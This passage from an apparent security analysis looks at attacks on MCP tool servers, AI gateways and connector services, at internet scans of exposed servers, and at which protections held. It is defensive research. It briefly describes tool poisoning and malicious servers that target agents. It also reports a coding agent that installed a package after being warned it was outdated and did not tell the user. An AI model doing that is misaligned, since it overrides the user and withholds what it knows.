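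The TypeScript library had similar trouble a few weeks later. The project disclosed five flaws on 20 October, and fixing three of them requires developers to change their own code as well as update, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). One flaw could send one client's answers to another, the same effect as Asana's bug, but in code that any developer might be using. Another let a server accept tokens issued for another service, which MCP's rules forbid.

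The attacker first tested Mittwald's server on 21 October, a day after the TypeScript notices. This may be a coincidence, and nobody has published evidence of a link. Mittwald has not said what its flaw was, and according to Martin it could lie either in software that Mittwald wrote itself or in one of the public MCP libraries. The attack would work nowhere else if the flaw was in Mittwald's code, but if it was in a library, other companies could have the same flaw, and the attacker would have had a working method for stealing tokens for at least eight days before Mittwald noticed. The report Mittwald has promised should therefore matter to many companies that have never dealt with the company.

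Criminals have attacked LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway. A gateway sits between a company's applications and its model providers, and it can hold a key for each provider as well as connections to internal tools through MCP. Wiz watched decoy servers for 90 days, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes two flaws that attackers used on them. One let strangers reach the gateway's MCP functions without a valid key. The other, in a feature for testing tool servers, let someone with a login run commands on the gateway's computer, the kind of danger OX had described. Attackers used the second flaw to install a cryptocurrency miner, and some also searched the gateway's memory for its master key.

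Decoys show that attackers are trying, and what they do after getting in, but not how many real companies they have breached. Better evidence of real harm came in early September, when CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports the addition but does not give a number of victims. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, had published the flaw in the MCP functions and its fix on 8 July in *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), so operators had about two months to update before the news of the decoys came out.

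LiteLLM is a closer match for MOVEit than the MCP libraries are. Developers build a library into different programs, so an attack on one program may need changes before it works on the next. LiteLLM is a finished product that companies install in much the same form. Wiz found 3,074 gateways open to the internet in February, about as many as MOVEit had in 2023. Wiz's data also placed LiteLLM in roughly a third of cloud environments, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. A gang that found a new flaw of this kind before the maintainers did could attack most of the visible gateways in a weekend, as Cl0p did with MOVEit.

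The lack of known victims is less reassuring here than it would be for file transfer software, because thieves can sell AI keys without announcing a theft. The owner of a stolen key may see only a larger bill from a model provider, so a mass theft from gateways could look like hundreds of unrelated billing complaints for some time.

### Platforms that host many servers

Smithery is a directory of tool servers that also runs them for their developers. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that a developer could submit a server whose build instructions made Smithery read files outside that server's folder, a type of flaw known as path traversal. One of the files held a credential for Smithery's hosting account, which gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers. An attacker could have changed the code of any of them and read the API keys that users sent through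 them. GitGuardian reported the flaw in June 2025, and Smithery fixed it within days.

OffSeq's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise*, a security news service's summary, reports no known exploitation and rates the threat as medium severity. That rating seems low for a flaw that could have exposed the users of thousands of servers. Severity scores mostly describe what a flaw does to one system and tend to miss how many people depend on that system.

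The break-in at Railway sixteen months later followed much the same route, through a build system that held an overly powerful credential. The Smithery flaw would have become a mass breach if a thief had found it before GitGuardian did. A hosting platform already has the customers, the stored secrets and the uniform system that an attacker would otherwise have to look for.

### Malicious packages

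An attacker can also write the tool server. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email, and in 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp that let agents send messages through it. About fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 then added a line that sent the attacker a hidden copy of every outgoing email, as Rajora describes in *First-ever Malicious MCP Server in the Wild*. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. Koi Security found the change on 25 September and called this the first malicious tool server seen in real use. CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team, repeated that description in its *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025).

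Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. The fifth is a guess and the downloads include automated ones, so the true figure could easily be 50 or 1,000. Nobody has published a list of victims. The attacker did not need to exploit a flaw or steal a password, because users had installed the package and given it permission to send their mail.

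In late November 2026, Apiiro, another security company, described a campaign in which thieves put fake tool servers on GitHub, supposedly to help traders on two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to copy one from GitHub and point an agent such as Claude or Cursor at it. The server then installed a password stealer and a program that replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the thieves' own. In Apiiro's test on a Windows computer, this happened before the agent had called any tool, so asking users to approve each tool call, a common safeguard, would not have stopped it.

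The thieves worked hard to make their projects look popular. Of 1,319 accounts that had interacted with the projects, 1,222 appeared to be part of a batch of fakes, and a bot had made all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code. This worked on GitHub's search, where one of the group's projects came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried. Apiiro traced about $49,900 into 23 addresses since February. Victims may have lost more, because the stealer also took other data. The $49,900 is about one fifteenth of the charges that Railway's customers incurred, and the group took most of a year to collect it.

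Malicious packages are therefore a slow way to reach many victims, because thieves have to persuade each user separately. Taking over a package that thousands of people already run would be much faster, since many of them install updates without checking what has changed. Thieves have done this with other developer software. eSecurity Planet mentions TeamPCP, whose compromises of trusted tools led to large-scale credential theft. Rules requiring proof of who published a server would have exposed an impostor like postmark-mcp, but would not stop a thief who had taken over the real publisher's account.

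## Internet scans: how exposed tool servers are

Mittwald's customers learned of a flaw in its tool server because someone attacked it. Other servers may have flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Several research teams have scanned the internet to count the tool servers that strangers could reach, and others have read the servers' published code.

### How a scan works

Zhou and colleagues searched for tool servers in Shodan and FOFA, which index machines and services reachable from the internet. They looked for traces such as "mcp" in an address or a typical phrase in a reply. They confirmed that each server was live with an opening message, which also showed whether the server required a credential. A server that requires none will usually list its tools.

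Going further raises ethical problems, because running a stranger's tool might delete a record or reveal private data. For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys read the lists of tools and never ran one. Zhou and colleagues tested the sign-in process with their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have taken over somebody else's. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went furthest and called the tools with harmless test inputs. To confirm a database flaw, Padilla compared the size of two replies and kept neither. This restraint is right, but it limits the findings, because a researcher who doesn't open the records can't say how many of them are real.

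### How many servers ask for a credential

Of the 7,973 servers Zhou and colleagues found, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) exposed their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 (30.45 per cent) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29 per cent) used a fixed token or API key.

The open servers in the team's sample were mostly demonstrations, and only one held real customer records. The company that owned it had meant to use it internally and left out the sign-in by mistake, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Without the sample size, this one case does not give a rate. But if one open server in a hundred were like it, there would be about 32, somewhat fewer than the companies Cl0p named after the Windchill attacks. Those 32 would also be harder to steal from than the companies running Windchill, because a thief would have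 to find them among thousands of demonstrations and learn a different set of tools each time.

Estimates of the number of exposed servers vary widely. Goldberg, of the security company Knostic, found 1,862 in July 2025 and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools without requiring a credential. Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* gives 1,467, nearly three times its count of a few months before. Censys reported 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had begun looking only on 24 April, so much of that increase must come from its scanners finding services that were already online.

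The Censys count also leaves out servers that use OAuth properly, because its scanners could not have listed their tools. It is therefore more comparable to Zhou and colleagues' 3,233 open servers than to their 7,973, yet it is several times larger. The two teams searched differently, and a gap that large suggests that no scan so far is close to complete. The proportions within a scan are more useful than its total, if the reader knows which servers it left out.

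### Why every tested server had a flaw

Zhou and colleagues tested the sign-in process at 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every one. They had narrowed these down from 2,428 servers that used OAuth. They needed servers with automatic registration, which lets a new program register with the sign-in service and receive an identity immediately. Without it, the researchers would have had to arrange access to each server by hand.

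| Reason for leaving servers out | Left out | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: servers using OAuth | | 2,428 |
| Did not advertise automatic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicates of other entries | 387 | 731 |
| Needed no sign-in after all | 32 | 699 |
| Registration or connection failed | 257 | 442 |
| Strict company access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Skipped the user's part of the sign-in | 7 | 119 |

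The most common flaw, found at 114 of the 119 servers, was in automatic registration. The sign-in service would accept any program, including one set up to send the result of a victim's sign-in to an attacker. The researchers chose servers that had automatic registration, so they were bound to find this flaw more often than they would in a random sample. The 316 servers behind company controls probably include some of the best protected and some with the most to steal. The tests confirmed flaws at 119 of 2,428 servers, about 5 per cent, but the true share could be anywhere from that to 100 per cent.

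However, the selection does not explain all the flaws. At 81 servers, the sign-in service did not require PKCE, a one-time proof that the program collecting a token is the one that started the sign-in. At 72, the approval page did not show users where the result would be sent. Neither flaw depends on automatic registration. The team reports a total of 325 flaws, but its figures for the nine types add up to 335, so at least one of these numbers must be slightly off.

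Having at least one flaw is also common among ordinary OAuth providers. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 such providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could get round PKCE at 43 per cent of the providers that supported it, against 68 per cent of the tool servers. Tool servers look less secure than ordinary providers, but the gap is smaller than the finding that all of them had flaws suggests.

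To use most of these flaws, a thief has to persuade each account's owner to open a link and approve something. That resembles phishing, and it yields one account at a time. The MOVEit flaw gave the intruder every file on the server without any action by the server's users.

### Why 40.55 per cent and 91.8 per cent do not conflict

Padilla reports that 91.8 per cent of the servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, so this figure isn't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' share of open servers, which is less than half as large. In Zhou and colleagues' scan, 69.55 per cent of servers lacked OAuth, counting both the open ones and those that required keys or tokens.

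| Share of servers with | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |
| No OAuth, though perhaps a key or token | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |

The rest of the gap comes mostly from which servers were tested. Padilla ran the full tests only on servers that answered without a credential, so the 414 exclude any server that refused strangers from the first message, which pushes the figure up. The 22.8 per cent comes from the largest of four scans, in which 106 of 464 servers let anyone use their tools. That is lower than Zhou and colleagues' figure, perhaps because Padilla also drew on public directories, and the owners of listed servers expect strangers to find them.

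Three days after that scan, 193 of the 464 servers (41.6 per cent) no longer answered. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished software and programs on developers' laptops, though some servers may have been offline only briefly. Servers that disappear this quickly are poor targets for a gang that, like Cl0p, tests an attack for two years before using it. But of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous, only nine (22 per cent) had stopped answering. These servers may have lasted longer because people were using them for real work.

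Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the servers' maintainers. They include SQL injection, the same class of flaw as in MOVEit, in a program that searches a collection of documents. The automatic tests are weaker evidence, because they flagged 275 problems, not counting sign-in problems, and Padilla has not yet measured how many are false alarms. Padilla also counts 687 tools that can run commands on the server's computer. Censys published the same number in the spring for a different category, services that control the system they run on. The match may be an accident or a copying error, and the figure is weak evidence until someone explains it.

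### Flaws in the published code

Reading code lets researchers study servers they couldn't contact, including those that run on users' own computers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, obtained the code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in MCP's official registry in August 2026. A program searched the code for patterns that often indicate security problems. It flagged 9.57 per cent of the servers for exposure to the network, for example because they accepted connections from anywhere or had switched sign-in off.

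Kraishan then checked 42 of these flags by hand and judged 30 of them (71 per cent) real, which lowers the estimate from 9.57 to 6.83 per cent. For command injection, in which a server runs text from a request as a command, only 7 of 42 flags were real, and the estimate fell from 1.06 to 0.18 per cent. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* found an even higher share of false alarms in an AI search of more than 19,000 server repositories, where only 4.1 per cent of the vulnerabilities identified were exploitable. Prevalence figures taken straight from an automatic search may therefore be several times too high.

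Exposure is much rarer in Kraishan's study than in the live scans because only 36 per cent of the registry's records include the address of a remote server. Many of the other servers run on users' own machines, where outsiders can't contact them.

Kraishan also searched for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model, and found no case in 14,353 servers. Padilla's tests flagged it on 47 of 414 servers. Padilla's category is broader, since it includes tools that change after a user has approved them, but false alarms, which were not measured, probably explain more of the difference. Censys found one server that openly declared harmful intent, and judged it a deliberate demonstration. None of these studies would have counted postmark-mcp's hidden copying of email as poisoning, because it was in the program's code, not in the description.

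Another weakness is that a server may store one user's approval and use it for whoever calls next. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, because the server does not distinguish between callers. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 servers and classed 2,846 of them (46.4 per cent) as insecure in this way. They classed only 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the servers they did classify, they classed 53 per cent as insecure.

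These percentages cover quite different situations. The team found no check of any kind at 1,279 of the insecure servers, so those had no approval step to confuse. A missing check may do little harm on a laptop with a single user, but it is dangerous on a networked server that holds credentials for several people, as a connector service does. The code alone doesn't show how many servers are in that position. A smaller study by the same team is easier to interpret. Of 87 projects with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub users' marks of approval), eight had sign-in problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

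Popularity seems to offer little protection. Huang and colleagues classed 35 per cent of servers with more than 1,000 stars as secure, compared with 48 per cent of those with 50 or fewer, though the popular group had only 66 servers. Kraishan found the most popular tenth of servers somewhat safer than the least popular tenth, with no clear order in between. Popular servers matter most in a mass breach, so a careful user who picks the server with the most stars may be choosing a better target for attackers.

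### Listings that change and packages nobody repairs

Directories of tool servers can mislead in ways that a one-day scan won't show. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed by a researcher at OX Security, reviews 15,465 listings in five directories. After removing duplicates, OX had 5,095 host names, of which nearly 120 (2.3 per cent) no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for 4 to 12 dollars a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server, and so could take the place of a trusted server without exploiting any flaw.

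Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's study that had published more than one version, 370 kept their listed name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most were ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record what a server's tools do.

Some agents install servers that their makers have abandoned. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by Glow Labs, which read transcripts of coding sessions. A developer asks the agent to connect to GitHub, say, and the agent picks a package that Anthropic published as an example and has since archived, although GitHub maintains its own server. In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data. In one session, the agent looked the package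 up, was warned that it was out of date, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an agent had suggested or installed an abandoned server, so the 98 per cent figure shows where the name came from but doesn't measure how often agents do this. The 17.3 million downloads of such packages since July 2025 are a better sign of scale, though automated systems surely account for many of them. The researchers found four serious flaws in the old servers, though nobody had seen an attack that used them. The maintainers said no fix would come from that repository.

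### How attractive the open servers are

Censys grouped the servers it found by the names of their tools. In the April data, 1,056 servers offered direct database queries and 145 worked with email or other messages. About 90 had a tool with a name such as "run_command". An attacker who reached one of these might not need a software flaw to run commands, though a tool's name doesn't prove that it works. The scan also found some probable decoys. One, named "prod-corp-mcp-server", appeared on 18 different machines and displayed what looked like API keys. None of the keys seemed genuine.

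The data also help show whether one attack would work on many servers. Censys compared the sets of tools and found that 42.6 per cent of the services had exactly the same set as at least one other. The most common name, LangGraph, appeared on 362 services and the next on 343, far fewer than the 2,000 or more MOVEit servers exposed in 2023. Servers with different names may still share a library and its flaws, which this comparison would not reveal. Small numbers are also no protection, as Windchill showed. The open tool servers seem to be less attractive targets mainly because they hold little of value, and that could change quickly if companies put real data behind software they first tried out as a demonstration.

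### The access that scans cannot see

A scan counts each server once, whether it holds one person's to-do list or the credentials of a thousand companies. Composio held about 1.7 million live credentials but would have added a handful of entries at most, and a well-run sign-in page would have made it look safer than a hobbyist's test server.

Counts of the access users have approved come closer to measuring what a thief could gain. Google and similar services record each app that a user has allowed into an account, along with its permissions. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) covers 22,332 such apps. According to the company's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report*, the median company had 1,760 approvals and the largest 14,337. Of these approvals, 24.5 per cent reached the data that Google restricts most tightly. At that rate, the median company would have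 about 430 approvals reaching such data.

More than half of the AI apps held scopes that Google classes as sensitive or restricted, and 91 per cent of the AI apps had appeared in the previous 16 months. Among all apps, 4,335 approvals gave full access to a Gmail account, including sending and deleting, and 8,968 gave full access to files in Google Drive. Material Security sells protection against this kind of risk, and its customers may not be typical. The counts are fairly solid because they come from approval records rather than guesses about what a server does.

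The actions that tools offer are also becoming more powerful. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a study by Stein of 177,436 published tools. In that study, tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. If the same holds for connectors to mail and files, users will tend to approve wider scopes as well.

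Material Security found that 51.5 per cent of these approvals had gone unused for at least 90 days, and 1,526 of the unused ones still gave full access to a Gmail account. Each may still work for a thief who breaks into the company behind the app, and the account's owner has probably forgotten it exists.

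## Comparing victims: which protections held

Organisations caught in the same campaign often lost very different amounts of data. The thief who took Drift's tokens in August 2025 copied support records from some Drift customers but got nothing from at least one other. Such a contrast can serve as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher have divided similar organisations into groups. These comparisons are most informative when a log entry or the location of the flaw shows which of a careful company's protections made the difference.

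The table ranks six protections by the strength of the published evidence for them. A low-ranked protection may still work well, but its effect is hard to confirm.

| Rank | Protection | Best evidence | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on network addresses | A thief tried a stolen token and the service refused it | Customers whose connector company uses known addresses |
| 2 | Administration pages kept off the internet | One flaw was in pages that partners never needed | Organisations running their own server |
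| 3 | Cancelling stolen credentials | Thefts stopped afterwards, though some had already finished | Anyone whose data the thief had not yet copied |
| 4 | Fast patching | Scans that measured speed, but not harm avoided | Organisations the attackers had not yet reached |
| 5 | Allowing only the web paths a product needs | A reconstruction of two past attacks | Organisations running their own server |
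| 6 | Deleting old files and stored secrets | Reasoning, and one company's search of what it lost | People whose data or keys nobody needed to keep |

### Limits on network addresses

Some services let customers restrict a token to a list of network addresses. The service then rejects a stolen token used from any other address.

Okta, which sells sign-in software, used Drift and allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from a list of permitted addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), its logs recorded an attempt to use its stolen Drift token, which failed because it came from an address not on the list. Details of the attempt matched those Google had published about the thief.

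No other protection has evidence this direct, because the thief tried the kind of token that had worked on other victims and failed at a check that Okta can name. This is Okta's own account, and a security company gains from appearing well defended, but the feature it credits belongs to Salesforce. General competence in security is a less likely explanation, since other security companies were victims. Cyber Daily contrasts Okta with one of them, Tanium, whose stolen Drift token gave the thief limited access to its Salesforce data. Tanium's Salesforce account was exposed again in June 2026, when an intruder stole tokens from Klue, a business intelligence company. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) lists four more security companies among the victims.

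Okta also used Gainsight and escaped its breach in late 2025. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) gives the same explanation but describes no failed attempt, so the thief may never have tried Okta's token. Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident* (2025) reports that Salesforce detected suspicious requests from addresses outside the permitted list. This suggests that such a list can help a service notice a theft even when it does not block one.

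Drift and Gainsight had both made their address ranges available before the attacks, so any customer could have written a list of allowed addresses. Okta still describes setting up these limits as a significant effort, because it also limited its employees' access and had to route them all through a private network with fixed addresses. It adds that many online services do not offer a setting for restricting access by address.

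Cloudflare (2025), which runs networks that protect websites, recorded the Drift thief logging in to its Salesforce account first from Amazon's cloud and later from another hosting company. Drift itself ran in Amazon's cloud, so a customer whose list of permitted addresses included all of Amazon's would have let the thief in. Even a strict list gives no protection if the thief works from inside the connector company. The Composio intruder ran code in the area that makes customers' tool calls, and requests from there would presumably have come from Composio's usual addresses.

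Okta also recommends binding each token to the program that received it. The program holds a secret key and proves with each request that it has the key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Okta supports this recommendation by explaining how the measure works, but doesn't cite an attack that it stopped. An intruder who controlled the program could use the key too.

Some organisations escape without any protection they can name. Elastic (2025), a search software company, found that the Drift theft had not affected its Salesforce account but had exposed one mailbox that it had linked through Drift's email feature. Elastic may not have connected Drift to Salesforce, or the thief may not have tried to take its records. A list of Drift customers that lost nothing would therefore be poor evidence of what protected them.

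### Administration pages

GoAnywhere provides the clearest comparison among the file transfer campaigns. The program has one set of pages for people who exchange files and another for administrators. Fortra found that customers were at risk if they had left the administrators' pages open to the internet. Censys' *Months after first GoAnywhere MFT zero-day attacks* (2023) reports that the flaw did not affect the pages for exchanging files. A customer could therefore have blocked the attack, without knowing about the flaw, by closing the administrators' pages to outsiders, and every partner could have stayed connected.

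The location of the flaw explains this result better than general carefulness does. This evidence is limited because Fortra, which reported the pattern, had an interest in attributing the damage to customers' settings. Fortra also has not said how many customers had closed the pages and lost nothing, which would complete the comparison.

Many owners left the pages open even after the attacks. Censys found 179 public administration pages on 25 April 2023, about 46 per cent fewer than at the disclosure in early February, and 55 of them showed signs of running vulnerable versions. That implies about 330 pages at the start. If Cl0p's claim of 130 victims was accurate and all of them ran their own servers, the gang broke into about two in five of these servers, similar to its share of Windchill servers. The true share must be lower because some victims used Fortra's hosted service, where they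 could not close the page themselves.

### Cancelling stolen tokens

Cancelling a stolen token stops it from working even when the thief uses it from inside the victim's network, where address limits don't help. It prevents less harm if the thief has already copied a lot of data.

| Breach | First known access | Cancellation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Salesforce tokens | 8 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 12 days |
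| Drift, email tokens | 9 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 or soon after | At least 19 days |
| Gainsight | 23 October 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 27 days |
| Klue | 11 June 2026 | From 12 June; Salesforce disabled the app by 17 June | 1 to 6 days |

The cancellation of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August covered every customer at once. But the last activity that Larsen and colleagues date was two days earlier, so the thief may already have finished with most targets. The cancellation helped customers who still had records to lose, but their number is unknown.

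The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August, took some case data the next day, and spent hours studying how the support system worked. On 17 August the thief copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled the stolen token on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard of the theft on 23 August. Nobody could have reacted within those three minutes, but an alarm during the four and a half days of preparation would have prevented the main copying.

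The response to the Klue breach was faster, but the thief had taken data from several customers before the affected tokens were cancelled. ReliaQuest, one of the victims, noticed the intruder and alerted Klue, which cancelled the tokens after detecting the intrusion on 12 June. Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* (2026) reports that the intruder got in on 11 June with an old, unused testing credential that still worked. Cancelling that credential earlier would have blocked this way in.

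Leaked keys that nobody cancels can lead to much larger thefts. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who stole GitHub tokens using a leaked gateway key that was still valid. They then published a software package that stole credentials from others and installed a backdoor.

Cancellation also interrupts legitimate work. Salesloft took Drift offline and replaced customers' tokens along with its own passwords and secrets. While Gainsight's Salesforce connection was down, Gainsight's customers had to sign in to Gainsight directly, replace the keys to their cloud storage, reset some passwords and approve other connections again, according to Help Net Security's *Gainsight breach*.

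Some companies cannot cancel the credentials stolen from them because other services issued them. Northflank could close the hole in its own system, but Bot Mutiny reports that Northflank's customers had to cancel each key with the provider that issued it and check their bills for misuse. Defang replaced the credentials stolen on 12 November, which had stayed valid until then. It still had to ask customers who had installed its GitHub app to check their repositories and cloud accounts.

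### Composio's response as a worked case

Composio tried to cancel almost everything it held, and its public record shows how much of this a connector service can do alone. On 21 May 2026 it cancelled the connections it knew the thief had taken and, as a precaution, every user's GitHub token. Over the next three days it extended the cancellations to about 100 kinds of connection, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.

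Composio reported that cancellation failed for under 5 per cent of connections. If it held about 1.7 million connections, as its own percentages imply, that could mean up to 85,000 failures. Google, for example, refuses to cancel a token when a company's administrator has approved the app for the whole organisation, and the token keeps working until the administrator removes the app. These connections are probably among the more valuable, since an administrator's approval can cover many employees.

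The figure seems to leave out most API keys, which Composio discusses separately. Composio could cancel keys at only six providers, among them Vercel and Cloudflare. For the rest, users had to sign in to each service and replace the key themselves. Composio also asked more than 50 providers, including OpenAI and Shopify, to find and cancel exposed credentials. After the Drift theft, Okta had argued for a common standard that would let services pass on such warnings and cancel tokens automatically. Composio had to approach providers individually, which supports that argument, although Okta sells products that follow the standard.

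Composio's own API keys were easier to cancel because it had issued them. It first warned customers about these keys at 5 a.m. Pacific time on 23 May and began deleting all the old ones at 11 p.m. that day. Customers who missed the messages in those 18 hours found that their products had stopped working. Composio had already cancelled the 5,241 keys most likely to have leaked, and acknowledged that this might have caused outages for some customers.

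The company's service also suffered. Composio (2026) lists the following interruptions on its status page.

| What failed | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of all automatic notifications to customers' programs | 6 hours on 22 May | Composio had changed its internal secrets and misconfigured one service |
| Its command-line tool | More than a day from 24 May | Composio had cancelled every existing login |
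| The customer dashboard | 15 hours from 24 May | Composio was disguising code that the thief might have read |
| New connections through its MCP service | Nearly 3 days from 24 May | None given |
| Valid requests to run tools | 9 hours on 26 May | A firewall blocked them |

The response to the breach may not have caused all of these interruptions. The same page lists eight incidents in April, before the breach, so some interruptions were normal for Composio's customers. The first two rows are the strongest evidence that the response caused disruption, because Composio itself traced both failures to its security measures.

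Composio also introduced address limits in a hurry. It restricted existing API keys to the IP addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the attack, and then had to explain why valid keys were failing. Customers with changing addresses were the most affected. Composio advised them to create a new key with no address limit, which left them without the protection that had worked for Okta.

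Composio's customers had to act before the facts were clear. *Composio Security Incident* (2026), by Hyperagent, reports that Hyperagent, which runs AI agents, first heard that the breach affected a few of its customers' GitHub tokens. Two days later it found unusual activity in its Composio account and switched off every connection that used the service. It checked for itself that the cancelled OAuth tokens no longer worked, but it could do nothing about the API keys its users had entered.

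Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio first indicated it was unaffected, then recommended late on 23 May that all customers reset their connections. Hatz AI dropped the service and found official replacements for eight of its 14 integrations, but none for the other six, which included Gmail and Google Calendar. For those it suggested Zapier or Make, two other automation services, so customers who followed that advice would have moved their access from one hub to another.

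Mintlify, which makes software for publishing documentation, used Composio for some features of its Slack agent and automated workflows but kept its GitHub and GitLab connections in its own systems. After the breach, it disabled the features that relied on Composio and tried to cancel the credentials behind them. The thief never had access to the GitHub and GitLab connections through Composio, which shows that dividing connections limits what one break-in can reach. This is little evidence that Mintlify's systems are generally safer than Composio's, because nobody had attacked both.

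Composio has not published how many times someone tried to use a token after it was canceled, which would show how much harm the four days of disruption prevented. Users whose credentials the thief had copied but not yet used are the most likely to have benefited. GitHub users may have benefited least, because the thief had taken their tokens during an eight-hour attack and could have downloaded code immediately.

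### Patch speed after MOVEit

Organisations running MOVEit installed the fix unusually fast. Umbelino and Stone (2023) tracked them using internet scans by their company, Bitsight, in *New research reveals rapid remediation of MOVEit Transfer vulnerabilities*. By 12 July 2023, 42 days after Progress announced the flaw, at least 77 per cent of the affected organisations were no longer vulnerable. At the usual pace, reported in Bitsight's *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month*, reaching 77 per cent would take 29 months.

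The figure is a minimum, because the scanners could not recognise the fix in some older versions and counted those servers as possibly vulnerable. The starting point is less certain, because the scans began on 8 June and Bitsight (2023) assumed that every organisation had been vulnerable on 31 May. That assumption is reasonable for a flaw with no earlier fix, but the count may miss organisations that switched off their servers in the first week.

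Umbelino and Stone suggest that warnings from CISA and clear notices from Progress led owners to patch so quickly. Bitsight's wider research found that rapid fixes were 4.7 times more likely for flaws CISA had covered prominently. But CISA tends to warn about the most dangerous flaws, which owners would hurry to fix anyway. The publicity around the thefts probably mattered too. By 5 July, when three further MOVEit flaws were announced, any notice about MOVEit would have had owners' attention, and at least 44 per cent of affected organisations fixed those flaws within a week.

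Even this speed did not protect the first victims, because the attack began four days before the fix came out. If organisations had installed the fix at a steady pace after 31 May, half of them would still have been vulnerable nearly three weeks later. The security company Rapid7 (2023) warned that the update did not remove an intruder who already had access.

NCC Group's *Reflections on the MOVEit Data Breach a Year on* (2024) instead attributes the scale of the thefts to organisations that delayed patching through June and July. Some evidence supports this. Rapid7 was still responding to new compromises on 1 June, and an organisation that installed the fix on 31 May may well have escaped one of those. But the mass attack came before the fix, and Cl0p was naming victims during the weeks NCC Group describes, which could make earlier thefts look like new ones. Patching probably protected a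 minority of owners, but nobody has compared the losses of fast and slow patchers well enough to show how large that minority was.

It did not protect organisations whose data was on someone else's server, such as the colleges exposed through the National Student Clearinghouse. Cybersecurity Dive found that those colleges included five of the eight Ivy League universities.

Few owners seem to have gone further and removed MOVEit from the internet. Censys' *MOVEit Transfer* (2024) counted 2,700 servers in June 2024, up from 2,600 a year earlier.

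### Allowing only the web paths a product needs

A web application answers requests at many paths, the parts of a web address after the site's name, but outsiders usually need only a few of them. Team Cymru estimates that a typical file transfer product has about 15 legitimate paths, and recommends a filter in front of the server that allows only those. Under this approach, called default-deny, anyone can reach the login page, known partners can reach the paths for transferring files, and the filter blocks and records all other requests.

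Team Cymru argues that a filter allowing only permitted paths would have stopped the MOVEit attack, because neither the path used for the SQL injection nor the new path of the web shell was on the permitted list. The filter would also have refused the attackers' early probing and raised alerts. Even without a filter, owners could have searched their logs in February 2023, three months before the mass theft, for the addresses used against GoAnywhere and found probing of MOVEit from April 2022.

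The argument is weaker for Windchill. The attackers exploited a flaw in the login function and put their web shells under the login path, which an ordinary filter would have to allow. They also relied on a second flaw, at a path that describes the program's services to other software. Restricting that path to known partners would probably have broken the attack, according to Team Cymru, and any outsider's request for it would have raised an alarm.

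Both arguments are reconstructions from what investigators later learned, and nobody tested the filter against either attack. Team Cymru calls default-deny the most effective single measure, but a reconstruction can't establish that. An attacker blocked by a filter in 2021 could have spent the next two years looking for a flaw in the login page. The list of permitted paths is also for a generic product, and some partner's software might have needed the path that a real MOVEit customer blocked. A stronger test would compare MOVEit owners who already had such filters with similar owners who had none.

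The GoAnywhere case gives the idea some support, since closing the administrators' pages is a simple form of the same measure. Team Cymru sells data about internet traffic, so it has less to gain from this recommendation than a maker of web filters would.

### Deleting old files and stored secrets

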